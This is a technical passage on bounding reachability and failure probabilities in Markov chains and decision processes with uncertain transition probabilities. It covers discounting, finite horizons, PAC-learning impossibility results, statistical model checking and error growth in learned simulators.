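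Finally, we can collect more data where it narrows the bounds most. In the gambler's-ruin chain with n = 50, let the probability of moving down lie between 0.499 and 0.501 in every state. From the middle, the probability of ending at 0 is then between 0.45 and 0.55. Learning the exact probabilities for the 50 states nearest the two ends narrows the bounds to about 0.463 and 0.537. Learning them for the 49 middle states instead narrows the bounds to about 0.487 and 0.513, because a run that starts in the middle makes 74 percent of its visits to those states. The differences in value between neighbouring states are nearly constant in this chain, so we can choose which rows to sample from the number of visits alone. In other chains, we also need those differences, which the derivatives take into account.

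## Discounting and finite horizons as limits on error

If a leak probability is known only to lie between 0 and 0.001, the bounds on the probability of eventual failure are 0 and 1. The bounds become informative again if failures in the far future count for little or nothing. Discounting reduces the weight of an event slightly with each step, while a finite horizon excludes everything after step H.

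### Discounting as a random stop

Suppose that before each step, the run ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever state it is in. A run that would enter the goal set at step n then gets there with probability γⁿ. The discounted reachability probability is the average of γⁿ over all runs, counting 0 for runs that never enter the goal set. The average number of steps before the stop is

L = γ/(1 − γ),

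or 999 steps for γ = 0.999.

To bound the error, we couple the true and the estimated chain as we did for finite horizons, and stop both at the same moment. Let p be the largest possible probability that they part before the stop. They take another step with probability γ. In that step they part with probability at most ε, and otherwise they are in the same situation as before. So

p = γ(ε + (1 − ε)p), which gives p = γε/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

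If the chains stay together, either both enter the goal set or neither does, so the two discounted reachability probabilities differ by at most p. This bound is 1 − γ times Lobel and Parr's bound for discounted reward, because a reward of 1 − γ at every step from step n onwards has a discounted sum of γⁿ.

For γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.001, the bound is about 0.5, and the leak chain attains it. The bound also equals εL/(1 + εL), which is always below 1 and goes to 0 as ε does. The bound holds for every policy and every perturbation, including those that add or remove transitions. The discounted reachability probability is therefore continuous even where the undiscounted one jumps.

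Discounting removes the jumps because the random stop gives the run a way out of every set of states, so the closed sets that cause them no longer exist. For a state whose only transition is to itself, the equation h = h becomes h = γh, which only 0 solves.

### The case for discounting

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003), in *Discounting the future in systems theory*, borrow discounting from economics, where a payoff tomorrow is worth less than the same payoff today. They argue that in a system that runs indefinitely, a possible bug in the far future is less troubling than one today. They also note that small perturbations of a system change its discounted properties only slightly, and that a program can compute their values to any desired precision.

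Ordinary verification ignores how long a system is likely to exist. As de Alfaro (2003) explains in *Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus*, a run satisfies a reachability property even if it reaches the target long after the system's reasonable life expectancy. A safety property fails even if the expected time to the first violation is much longer than the system's expected lifetime. Two runs can agree for a billion steps and still get opposite verdicts because they differ at the next step. De Alfaro instead uses a discount factor γ, giving a run the value γⁿ if it reaches the target after n steps, and 1 − γⁿ if it stays in the safe set for n steps.

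Discounting also limits the effect of transition probabilities too small to measure. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani et al., 2023) describes a system that should stay in its starting state. One of two actions always keeps it there, while the other lets it leave with probability δ, and we don't know which is which. If δ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations is enough to tell the actions apart, although one is safe and the other is certain to fail eventually. With discounting, the choice hardly matters when δ is small enough. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the wrong action has a discounted failure probability of only about 0.0001.

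### Discounted temporal logics

*Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* (de Alfaro, Faella et al., 2003) applies discounting to the logic CTL. Formulas have values between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and the temporal operators give less weight to later states. Unlike PCTL, this logic has no probability thresholds, and the value of each formula changes continuously with the transition probabilities.

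How quickly it changes depends on the formula. One operator averages a value over the run, with weight (1 − γ)γⁱ on step i. Applied to "has failed" in a leak chain with a leak of 10⁻⁶ and γ = 0.999, it gives about 0.001. Applying it again to the result is equivalent to adding another random wait before we check for failure. After 1,000 nested applications the value is 0.63, while without the leak it stays at 0. (The printed robustness theorem covers two definitions of the logic. For one of them it limits how deeply formulas can be nested, but for the other it claims that a single accuracy works for all formulas. Nested averages are a counterexample to this claim.)

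In discounted LTL, "eventually p" has the value γⁿ if p first holds at step n, and "always p" has the value 1 − γⁿ if p first fails at step n. Alur and colleagues combine two conflicting requirements, "p always holds" and "p eventually fails". Together they are a contradiction, so their ordinary probability is 0, but their discounted value is the smaller of 1 − γⁿ and γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, a policy that lets p fail after 69 steps achieves the highest possible value, about 0.5.

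Discounting can also make the best policy more complicated. If all operators in a formula share one discount factor, a policy with finite memory is enough. With different factors, the best policy may need unbounded memory to track how long the run has lasted, and Alur and colleagues list computing such policies as an open problem. For a property such as "infinitely often", the choice of discounting scheme isn't obvious. De Alfaro mentions schemes based on the time until the first visit and on the number of visits.

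### Postponed failures

A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per step is certain to fail eventually. With γ = 0.999, its discounted failure probability is 0.000998. This number is insensitive to small errors because it is the probability that the system fails before a random stop, which comes after 999 steps on average, rather than the probability that it ever fails. If the system runs for ten million steps, it fails with probability 0.99995.

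In discounted CTL, the value rises with the time a system works well, even if the system always breaks in the end. De Alfaro and colleagues consider this an advantage. It makes sense for comparing the quality of two systems that will both wear out, but it is a problem if the policy can choose when to take a risk.

Take the machine that we can shut down with a 1 percent risk of destroying it, and suppose that waiting leaks to failure with probability 10⁻⁶ per step. For γ = 0.999, we get:

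| Policy | Discounted failure probability | Probability of ever failing |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| Wait 1,000 steps, then shut down | 0.0043 | 0.011 |
| Wait for ever | 0.0010 | 1 |

Discounting reverses the ranking. Waiting forever seems ten times safer than shutting down, although it is certain to destroy the machine. Even a policy that waited and then deliberately destroyed the machine at step 5,000 would have a discounted failure probability of only 0.0077, including the risk from the leak, compared with 0.01 for shutting down at once.

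### Mission times

A finite-horizon question has a clear physical meaning if H is the length of a mission. For example, ten minutes of taxiing at ten control steps per second is 6,000 steps. The coupling bound guarantees the failure probability over this time to within 0.01 only if the row error is at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

A discounted probability has an equally direct meaning only if the mission's length is random and its chance of ending is the same at every step. About 37 percent of such missions last longer than the average, and about 5 percent last more than three times as long. A device that its owner might discard on any day could fit this description, but an aircraft taxiing to the runway doesn't.

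Discounting resembles a finite horizon in that steps far in the future hardly affect the value. If two runs agree for the first T steps, their discounted values differ by at most γᵀ. For γ = 0.999, the first 4,603 steps determine the value to within 0.01. Alur and colleagues use such a cut-off to reduce learning a policy for discounted LTL to a finite-horizon problem.

They also mention that using a logic for finite runs directly has the drawback of losing some distinctions. "p holds infinitely often" and "p holds at every step from some point on" both reduce to "p holds at the last step".

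A policy can also postpone failure past a finite horizon. If the machine has no leak, a policy that waits H steps and then shuts it down has a failure probability of 0 within the horizon but 0.01 overall.

### From bounded to unbounded reachability

The unbounded reachability probability exceeds the bounded one by the probability of first entering the goal set after step H. A run can do this only if it is still undecided at step H, meaning it has not reached the goal set but still can. A limit on the absorption time therefore limits the difference. Let T_max be the longest expected absorption time from any state. By Markov's inequality, at most half of all runs are still undecided after 2T_max steps, at most a quarter after 4T_max, and so on.

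For the machine with good, worn and critical conditions, starting from good, the values are:

| Horizon H | Failure probability within H steps | Still undecided | Later failures left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.741 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.360 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.128 | 0.024 |
| 50 | 0.142 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| No limit | 0.143 | 0 | 0 |

T_max is 10.6 steps, so the halving argument guarantees an accuracy of 0.001 after about 212 steps, although 50 are almost enough.

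A longer horizon leaves out fewer failures but lets errors in the transition probabilities accumulate over more steps. Suppose the row error is 0.0001 and, from every undecided state, the true machine has at least a 0.15 probability of failing or retiring within two steps. With a horizon of H = 86, failures after the horizon add at most about 0.0009 to the true failure probability, and the coupling bound limits the error from the transition probabilities to 0.0086. The model's 86-step failure probability is therefore within 0.0095 of the true failure probability over an unbounded horizon.

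Discounting gives a weaker guarantee. It lowers the reachability probability by at most (1 − γ)T, where T is the true absorption time from the starting state, because 1 − γⁿ is at most n(1 − γ). For the machine, T is 10.29, and the sum of this bound and the discounted error bound is smallest when γ is about 0.997, where it equals 0.063. Discounting reduces the weight of early failures as well as late ones, while a horizon counts every failure up to step H in full.

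Both guarantees hold even if the model contains spurious leaks. If we know that the model adds no route to failure from a state that really has none, we need neither a finite horizon nor discounting, because the absorption-time bound εT is then only 0.001.

### Ending in a safe set

We don't need to know the true absorption time if we can prove by other means that some set of states is permanently safe. For an airplane, such a state might be standing at the gate with its engines off. We then count a run as a success only if it is in the safe set at step H and has not failed earlier, and we count all other runs as failures, including unfinished ones.

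Success must now occur within H steps, so the coupling bound applies, and the result holds for all time because a successful run can never fail later. In the machine's model, the probability of not having retired safely after 86 steps is 0.143. With a row error of 0.0001, the true probability is at most 0.152, and the probability that the machine ever fails is also at most 0.152. Requiring success by step H also removes the incentive to postpone failure, because a policy that is still waiting at step H has not succeeded.

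The result depends entirely on the proof that the set is safe. If retired machines return to service with probability 0.0001 per step, the true probability of eventual failure is 1, not 0.152. If a known risk remains, we can add it to the bound.

### Certifying one period at a time

Some systems never reach a final safe state, because their owners keep using them. We can divide their operation into periods, such as days. Let R be a set of states in which a day may begin. Suppose that from every state in R, the probability of failing during the day or ending it outside R is at most f. Then a system that starts in R fails within n days with probability at most nf. The days don't have to be independent, because the limit f holds for every starting state in R, whatever happened before.

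Dividing the time into periods doesn't reduce the worst-case error. With 1,000 steps per day and a row error of 10⁻⁶, the error in one day's failure probability is at most 0.001. Over 365 days, these daily bounds add up to 0.365, slightly more than the 0.306 that the coupling bound gives for the whole year. To keep the total failure probability for a year below 0.01, the daily failure probability, including its error, must be at most 0.000027.

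Certifying one day at a time lets us act between days. An inspection can confirm that the system is still in R, new observations can improve the transition probabilities, and we can take the system out of service if the next day's limit is too high. A one-day certificate also doesn't cover the distant future, where the bound would be vacuous. But the inspection has to detect every relevant change. If it can't detect a growing crack, the system may begin the day outside R without anyone noticing.

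### Choosing γ or H

Suppose we know ε and can tolerate an error of a. Solving the two error bounds for H and γ gives

H ≤ ln(1 − a)/ln(1 − ε) and γ ≤ a/(a + ε(1 − a)).

| Row error ε | Tolerated error a | Largest H | Largest γ | Average steps before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.9099 | 10.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 105 | 0.9910 | 111 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 10,050 | 0.99990 | 10,101 |
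| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 105,360 | 0.999991 | 111,111 |

For small errors, both methods allow about a/ε steps. If the mission is longer than that, choosing a smaller H lowers the bound but leaves part of the mission uncovered. Covering all of it requires more accurate transition probabilities or more knowledge of the system, such as its support or absorption time.

No choice of γ or H works for every system. If a leak is much smaller than 1 − γ and 1/H, the discounted and bounded failure probabilities are both close to 0, even though the system is certain to fail eventually. Moving γ closer to 1 brings back the discontinuity. For any fixed ε > 0, the error bound γε/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) and the leak chain's discounted failure probability both approach 1 as γ does. This is why Chatterjee needed a bound for parity objectives that doesn't depend on the discount factor.

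The choice of policy has a similar problem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no choice of rewards and discount factor, fixed in advance, always leads to the policy with the highest reachability probability. For an example in the spirit of that proof, suppose one action reaches a target in the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never does. The other action leads to a waiting state, from which the run reaches the target with probability q per step, and so eventually with probability 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and q = 0.001, the discounted values are 0.89 for the first action and 0.09 for the second, so discounting favours the wrong one. Raising γ to 0.9999 corrects this, since the values become 0.90 and 0.91. But if q is 0.0001, the value of waiting falls to 0.50, and discounting again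 favours the wrong action.

They also show that a long-run average of rewards can represent reachability exactly. This avoids the wrong ranking, but the average jumps whenever the reachability probability does.

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) constructs rewards and discount factors from an LTL formula so that the policy that maximizes discounted reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues (2023) pointed out that such methods rely on parameters that depend on the unknown transition probabilities. In the waiting-state example, we would need a positive lower bound on q before we could choose γ.

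## What can be learned from data about unbounded reachability

In the waiting-state example, we could choose a suitable discount factor only if we already had a lower bound on an unknown probability. We face the same problem when we learn a policy from data. Learning algorithms are usually required to be probably approximately correct (PAC). This means that, for any accuracy a and permitted chance of error δ we choose, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of success is within a of the best possible. We must also be able to bound the number of samples in advance from a, δ and the numbers of states and actions alone. Such algorithms exist for finite horizons and discounted rewards, but not for unbounded reachability.

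### Two systems that produce the same data

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether it holds. "The pump runs for the next two steps" is finitary, but "the robot eventually reaches its goal" and "the machine never fails" are not.

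The proof uses two systems, each with a waiting state that has a red and a blue button. In one system, pressing red leads to the goal with probability p, and pressing blue leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the system stays in the waiting state. In the other system, the buttons are swapped. Always pressing the button that can lead to the goal reaches it with probability 1, while always pressing the other button never reaches it.

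Until a press has an effect, the two systems produce identical data. Whatever policy the algorithm returns, its success probabilities in the two systems add up to 1, because the press that ends the wait leads to the goal in exactly one of them. For any a below 1/2, the policy therefore can't be within a of the best in both. If no press has had an effect, the algorithm fails in at least one of the systems with probability 1/2 or more. N samples all have no effect with probability at least (1 − p)^N, so δ must be at least half of that, which gives

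N ≥ ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is 2,302 samples if p = 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as we like, no limit on N works for all systems. The bound holds even if the algorithm can choose the system's state before each sample.

Letting the algorithm decide when to stop doesn't help either, because it would also have to stop in a system where neither button ever does anything. If p is small enough, the algorithm almost certainly gets the same data from one of the two systems above as it would from that system, so it stops at the same point without having found the right button.

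To cover other formulas, Yang and colleagues show that every formula that isn't finitary has a pattern that gives one verdict if it repeats forever, but the opposite verdict if a certain continuation follows any finite number of repetitions. They build the waiting state to produce the repeating pattern and one of the exits to produce the continuation.

In tests of several published learning algorithms, the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy nine times out of ten rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

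Alur and colleagues proved a similar result in 2021 for safety objectives and algorithms that never have to stop. Such an algorithm proposes a new policy after every step and must, with high probability, propose at most N bad ones. The proof uses two systems. In one, the starting state is safe forever and the alternative state has a small probability of moving to failure at each step, and in the other these roles are swapped. If that probability is small enough, the first 2N + 1 samples from either system almost always contain no move to failure. No policy is good in both systems, so at least N + 1 of the first 2N + 1 policies are bad in one of them. Alur and colleagues write out the proof for safety and state that a modified version covers reachability.

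### What data can show without further assumptions

Even for a single Markov chain, where there is no policy to choose, it is still difficult to bound the reachability probability from above. We can always compute a lower confidence limit, because runs that enter the goal set prove that it is reachable. But if we gave every closed set outside the goal set a tiny probability of moving into it, the reachability probability would rise to 1 while a finite record of observations would stay almost unchanged. A procedure whose upper limits are right 95 percent of the time for every possible system must therefore return the useless limit 1 at least 95 percent of the time. This is a problem for safety verification, which needs an upper limit on the failure probability.

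Systems whose runs visibly end are an important exception. Suppose that with probability 1 the system either fails or returns to its starting state. The fraction of observed runs that end in failure then estimates the probability of failing before the next return, and a chain learned from complete runs gives exactly that fraction. Regardless of the number of states, a standard stopping rule for estimating frequencies needs at most about 38,000 runs for an accuracy of 0.01 with 99.9 percent confidence, and only about 1,000 if the probability is close to 0 or 1.

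If some runs never end, we have to decide when to stop watching them. Each of the following assumptions gives us a way to decide.

### A lower limit on transition probabilities

*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) uses p_min, the smallest positive transition probability, to recognise when a run has entered a closed set. A positive lower bound on p_min also works. The method looks for a set of states that the run keeps revisiting without leaving. If the set had an exit, some state in it would lead out with probability at least p_min, and the chance of missing that exit in k visits to the state would be at most (1 − p_min)^k. With p_min = 0.01, about 500 visits to every state in the set are enough for 99 percent confidence.

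A run may seem stuck in a set of states several times before it really is, and each time the simulation could stop too soon. Daca and colleagues therefore allow an error probability of δ/2 for the first suspected set, δ/4 for the second, and so on, which adds up to at most δ. With p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the first suspected set needs 757 visits to each state, and each later set needs only about 69 more visits per state than the one before.

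For reachability, the method can err only by stopping a run that would have reached the goal later, so the expected estimate is too low by at most δ. The method needs neither the number of states nor a list of transitions. It extends to LTL by combining the chain with an automaton, but the expected estimate can then be too high or too low.

In tests on standard models, the task was to decide whether a reachability probability was above or below a threshold, with a margin of 0.01 on either side. The method took 31 seconds for a model with 1,719 trillion states and p_min = 0.5, and 570 seconds for one with 10 billion states and p_min = 4.7 × 10⁻⁷. But it timed out on an artificial chain with only 39 states and p_min = 0.5, which a conventional model checker solved in two seconds from the full model. The running time depends on how soon runs settle and how often they appear to have settled when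 they haven't.

With several actions, we also have to find the best policy. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, build a partial model from simulations and compute lower and upper bounds on the reachability probability. (A stochastic game is an MDP in which an opponent chooses some of the actions.) From the observed frequency of each transition, they subtract a margin of

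√(ln(1/δ_T)/(2n)),

where n is the number of times they sampled the action and δ_T is the permitted chance of error for that transition. The remaining probability counts as failure to reach the goal in the lower bound and as success in the upper bound.

In the paper's example, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with probability 1/2 each. If five samples include one success and four dead ends, and δ_T is 0.1, the margin is 0.48. The lower bound on the probability of the dead end is therefore 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal falls to 0.68. After 500 samples, the bounds on reaching the goal are about 0.45 and 0.55. An earlier algorithm would need more than a billion steps in this example before its first update.

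Lowering the upper bound for a set of states where a policy can keep the run forever requires confidence that the set is an end component. The argument Daca and colleagues use also applies here, and it requires ln δ_T/ln(1 − p_min) samples of every action that seems to stay in the set.

They ran the algorithm for 30 minutes on 16 standard benchmarks, once given only p_min and once also given the number of possible next states for every action. The table shows the gap between the bounds for four of these models. The last column gives the number of steps that the earlier algorithm's guarantee requires before that algorithm updates anything.

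| Model | States | Gap with p_min only | Gap with number of next states | Steps before the earlier algorithm's first update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 0.171 | 0.009 | 10³³⁸ |
| csma-2-2 | 1,038 | 0.285 | 0.001 | 10¹⁸⁸⁸ |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.059 | 0.00007 | 10⁵⁹⁹⁸ |
| firewire | 83,153 | 1 | 0.006 | 10¹²⁹⁴³⁰ |

With only p_min known, the gap between the upper and lower bounds was below 0.1 for six of the 16 benchmarks, and for five the bounds stayed at 0 and 1. When the number of next states of each action was also known, the gap was below 0.1 for all 16 and below 0.01 for all but one. Knowing this number helps because, once that many next states have been observed, thousands more samples aren't needed to rule out another.

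These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem because nothing guarantees that the algorithm's bounds will be close together by a particular time. We can stop the algorithm at any time, and its bounds are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. Ashok and colleagues also describe a version that always reaches the required accuracy, but they say it needs an infeasibly large number of simulations.

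If the system is a program or a formal model, we can often read p_min from the code, even when there are too many states to list. Daca and colleagues add that chemists typically know limits on reaction rates. For a physical machine, someone would have to rule out every event rarer than p_min, which is almost the same as knowing how the machine can fail.

The assumption still has an advantage when there is a failure mode that nobody has listed. The method needs no list, so it will probably detect the failure mode if its probability is at least p_min. If the probability is lower, the method can give a wrong answer with high nominal confidence. Suppose we set p_min to 0.001 but a state leaks to failure with probability 10⁻⁶. The method stops after 4,603 visits with a nominal confidence of 99 percent. In more than 99 percent of cases, it will not have observed the leak and will classify the state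 as safe, although the state is certain to fail eventually.

Setting p_min to 10⁻⁹ would cover this leak, but would require about 4.6 billion visits to each state of a suspected closed set. A fast simulator can make that many visits to each of a few states, but a machine that takes ten steps per second would need almost 15 years for one state.

### A limit on the time to settle

We can limit how long the system takes to show its long-run behaviour instead of limiting how rare a transition can be. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, call this time the ε-recurrence time, where ε is our accuracy a, not the row error. The ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − a, a run of T steps visits every state of some recurrent class twice. For an MDP, T is the largest such time over all policies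 that depend only on the current state.

Learning is easy for a Markov chain if we know T. We simulate runs of T steps and assume that each run stays forever in the last set of states it seems unable to leave. This assumption is wrong for at most a fraction a of the runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2a²) runs keep the sampling error below a with probability at least 1 − δ, so the total error is then at most 2a. For a = δ = 0.05, that is 738 runs.

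MDPs are harder because the algorithm must also try out the actions. Perez and colleagues treat every insufficiently sampled action as if it led to success. The best policy in this optimistic model either performs well or reaches such actions and collects the missing data. Learning ends when the policy can no longer reach an insufficiently sampled action within T steps in the learned model. The number of samples is polynomial in T and the other quantities, and the resulting policy is within 6a of the best.

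But the algorithm needs to know every transition probability to within a/(|S|T). With ten states, T = 1,000 and a = 0.01, this tolerance is one in a million. Hoeffding's inequality then requires nearly 2 trillion samples of an action to estimate one of its transition probabilities with 95 percent confidence. Even then, the guarantee for the policy is only 0.06.

Perez and colleagues also give an upper bound on T for when we know only p_min:

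T ≤ 2|S| ln(a/2)/ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

This bound on T is rarely useful. In the gambler's-ruin chain with 101 states, starting in the middle with a = 0.1, the true value of T is about 5,200 steps, while the bound is about 1.5 × 10³³.

We can't safely estimate T from the data, because it can jump in the same way as the reachability probability. A state that never moves has T = 1. If the process leaves that state with probability 10⁻⁹ per step, T is about 3 billion for a = 0.05. A record of a few million steps would look the same in both cases. A limit on T therefore has to come from the design, such as a timer that ends every mission after an hour. A limit derived from a list of known failure modes is wrong if the list omits a slow failure.

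### A known set of possible transitions

The third assumption is that we know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The reachability probability then varies continuously with the transition probabilities, but as the two-exit chain shows, a small row error can still change it a lot if the exits are rare. To give a guarantee, we also need to know how quickly runs are decided, which under this assumption we can compute from the learned model.

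A state is undecided if it is outside the goal set but can reach it. The conditioning of a chain for k steps is the smallest probability, over all undecided starting states, that a run leaves the undecided states within k steps. This is the q in our bound on the absorption time. We choose the smallest k for which q is positive. This k is at most the number of states, because every undecided state has a path to the goal that visits no state twice.

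Let Δ be a limit on the sum of absolute errors in each row (the L1 norm), which is twice the row error ε. If the two chains have the same support, their reachability probabilities differ by less than

kΔ/q.

For the proof, let E(t) be the largest difference, over all undecided states, between the two chains' probabilities of reaching the goal within t steps. We first switch from one chain's rows to the other's for the first k steps only, which changes the result by at most kΔ. Runs that are decided after these k steps contribute no further error. The others have probability at most 1 − q, and each contributes at most E(t − k). So

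E(t) ≤ kΔ + (1 − q)E(t − k).

Repeating this gives kΔ(1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …) = kΔ/q.

In the two-exit chain, k = 1 and q = 2τ, so the bound is Δ/(2τ), while the actual error can be Δ/(4τ). The bound from the absorption time, kε/q, is half as large and exact for this chain.

The two chains play the same role in the proof, so we can compute q from the learned chain. A state that reaches the goal with probability 1 in one chain does so in every chain with the same support, so we can count such states as decided too.

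### One learned chain for every CTL formula

The same bound lets us learn a chain that is accurate for every path property built from CTL formulas, even before we choose one. As we saw, chains with the same support agree on which states satisfy a CTL formula, so the probability of "A until C" is a reachability probability. "A always holds" has the same probability as "A until a state from which A can never fail". We therefore need only B, the largest value of k/q over all possible goal sets.

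Learning proceeds in short runs. Each one starts in the initial state and stops as soon as a state occurs for the second time. We count the transitions and then smooth the counts by adding a small number α for every possible transition (Laplace smoothing), which keeps the support right. For a state with n observations and m possible next states, the method uses

α = n²d/(10m² × the largest count),

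where d is the accuracy so far for that state's row. The smoothing then adds at most a tenth of d to the error. If n = 1,000, m = 2, d = 0.04, and one of the two next states never occurred, then α = 1 and the missing transition gets a probability of 1/1,002.

After each run, we recompute B from the smoothed chain. Learning stops when every state has at least (1.1B)² times as many observations as are needed to estimate a single frequency to accuracy a. Smoothing alone can't end learning by filling in unobserved exits. In the two-exit chain, if neither exit has been observed, smoothing gives q = d/45, so the error limit stays at 45, which is vacuous.

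The method was tested with a = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 on five systems: two with three states, two cliques of 30 and 200 states in which every state moves to each state with equal probability, and a 64-state model of nine components that break and get repaired. In the first four, accuracy for all of CTL took 4.3 to 7 times as many observations as accuracy for one failure property, the probability of failing before the next return to the start. The repair model took so much longer that it was run only once. To be accurate for every formula, the algorithm must repeatedly visit the state in which all nine components are broken, and ordinary runs almost never reach it. The failure property requires no visits to that state, because its absence from the runs already shows that it is rare.

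The developers also repeated the learning 1,000 times for each of the three-state systems. The learned failure probability was within 0.1 of the true one in 999 repetitions for one system and 995 for the other, when 950 would have been enough.

These checks cover only one property in small systems, and for larger rows the stopping rule ends learning too early. It limits the error in each transition probability, whereas the theorem needs a limit on the sum of these errors. In the 30-state clique, the rule allows learning to stop after roughly 200 observations of each state. The row error is then typically about 0.15, so for each state there is some group of next states whose total probability is off by more than the permitted 0.1. The rule also treats states that are certain to reach the goal as decided for every formula, which isn't valid for "no return to the start until failure". For that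 formula, a run in the clique ends in return or failure with probability 2/30 per step, so k/q is 15 instead of 1.

Correcting both points with standard inequalities would require about 300,000 observations of each state in the 30-state clique. Most of these are probably unnecessary, because sampling errors partly cancel.

For the two-exit chain, we can calculate how many observations are really necessary. Only the exits matter, and 185 observed exits are enough to estimate the reachability probability to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. The stopping rule asks for much more:

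| Exit probability τ | Observations for 185 exits | Observations required by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 925 | 4,400 |
| 0.001 | 92,500 | 14 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 93 million | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 93 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

The rule controls the absolute error in the row, so it has to allow for errors that favour one exit over the other. We need to know only the ratio of the exit probabilities, so the real requirement grows only with 1/τ. But even this requirement can't be met for most physical systems when τ is 10⁻⁹.

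Designers can list the possible transitions of a protocol they specified, but a list for a machine that operates outdoors assumes that nothing else can happen to it. In the earlier example, the machine fails with probability 1/7. If retired machines also return to service with probability 0.0001 per step, but nobody has listed that transition, the true failure probability is 1. Smoothing adds nothing to an unlisted transition, so the learned probability stays near 1/7, and its calculated error limit shrinks as the data accumulate. The method based on p_min would probably detect the return if we had set p_min to 0.0001, because it requires observing a retired machine for about 46,000 steps before treating retirement as permanent.

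Listing every conceivable transition isn't a solution either, because smoothing would then give the model leaks that the real system doesn't have.

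## Learned simulators with continuous states and their use in safety verification

We can estimate transition probabilities by counting transitions only if the same states recur. A position or speed almost never takes exactly the same value twice, so researchers instead fit a function, often a neural network, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. This function serves as a learned simulator, or world model, and applying it repeatedly produces a simulated run, called a rollout.

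### Nearly identical models with a row error of 1

Suppose a cart moves from position x to 0.9x + 0.1, while the simulator moves it to 0.9x + 0.1001. Each next-state distribution puts all its probability on a single point, and the points differ, so the total-variation distance between them is 1. It would also be 1 if the simulator put the cart a kilometre away. In both cases the coupling bound is vacuous after one step.

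*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) compares two models that randomly add or subtract a fixed amount, c₁ in one and c₂ in the other. Unless the amounts are equal, the total-variation distance is 1, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which maximum-likelihood training minimizes, is infinite. The paper recommends the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance between the two models' outcomes over all couplings. Here it equals |c₁ − c₂|, which is 0.0001 for the cart.

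Noise can make total variation useful again. If both models add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their predictions differ by 0.001, the row error is about 0.004, but it rises to 0.38 if the standard deviation is 0.001.

### How displacement grows

Let e be the largest Wasserstein distance between the true and simulated next state, over all states and actions. The Lipschitz constant K is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states. If the real and simulated states are a distance d apart, one more step can increase this to Kd, and the simulator's own error adds at most e. Starting from the same state, the displacement after H steps is therefore at most

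e(1 + K + … + K^(H−1)) = e(K^H − 1)/(K − 1),

or He if K = 1. Asadi and colleagues prove this for a fixed sequence of actions. We can use the Lipschitz constant of either the real system or the simulator, whichever is smaller. For e = 0.001, the limits are:

| K | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0065 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 0.010 | 0.17 | 2,096 |
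| 1.1 | 0.016 | 138 | 2 × 10³⁹ |

The error reaches the limit if the system moves from x to Kx, the simulator predicts Kx + e, and both start at 0. In other systems the limit can be far higher than the actual error. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a grid with obstacles, where K is 2 because an obstacle can block one of two neighbouring positions and not the other. After 20 steps the limit is about a million times e, even if runs seldom pass such a spot.

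Although the simulator's own constant is enough, training a simulator to have a small K may increase e. If the real system moves from x to 1.1x and the simulator from x to 0.9x, their next states differ by 0.2|x|, which is below 0.001 only when x is within 0.005 of 0.

A controller that reacts to the state also changes K. If the next state is 1.1x plus the action, the action −0.3x lowers K from 1.1 to 0.8. If the next state is 0.9x plus the action, the action −2x overcorrects and raises K from 0.9 to 1.1. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore bounds the error in discounted reward with a factor for the simulator and the policy together.

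### From displacement to failure

Entering the goal set is a yes-or-no event, so a tiny displacement can change its probability from 0 to 1. Suppose the cart starts at 0 and fails if it reaches position 1. The real cart gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it, while the simulated cart approaches 1.001 and fails at step 66. Here K is 0.9 and the two positions never differ by more than 0.001, but the failure probability is 0 for the real cart and 1 for the simulated one.

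We can still get an upper limit on the real failure probability by adding a margin around the failure set. If the real and simulated positions are never more than m apart, then whenever the real cart reaches 1, the simulated cart reaches at least 1 − m. The probability that the simulated cart reaches 1 − m is therefore at least as large as the real failure probability.

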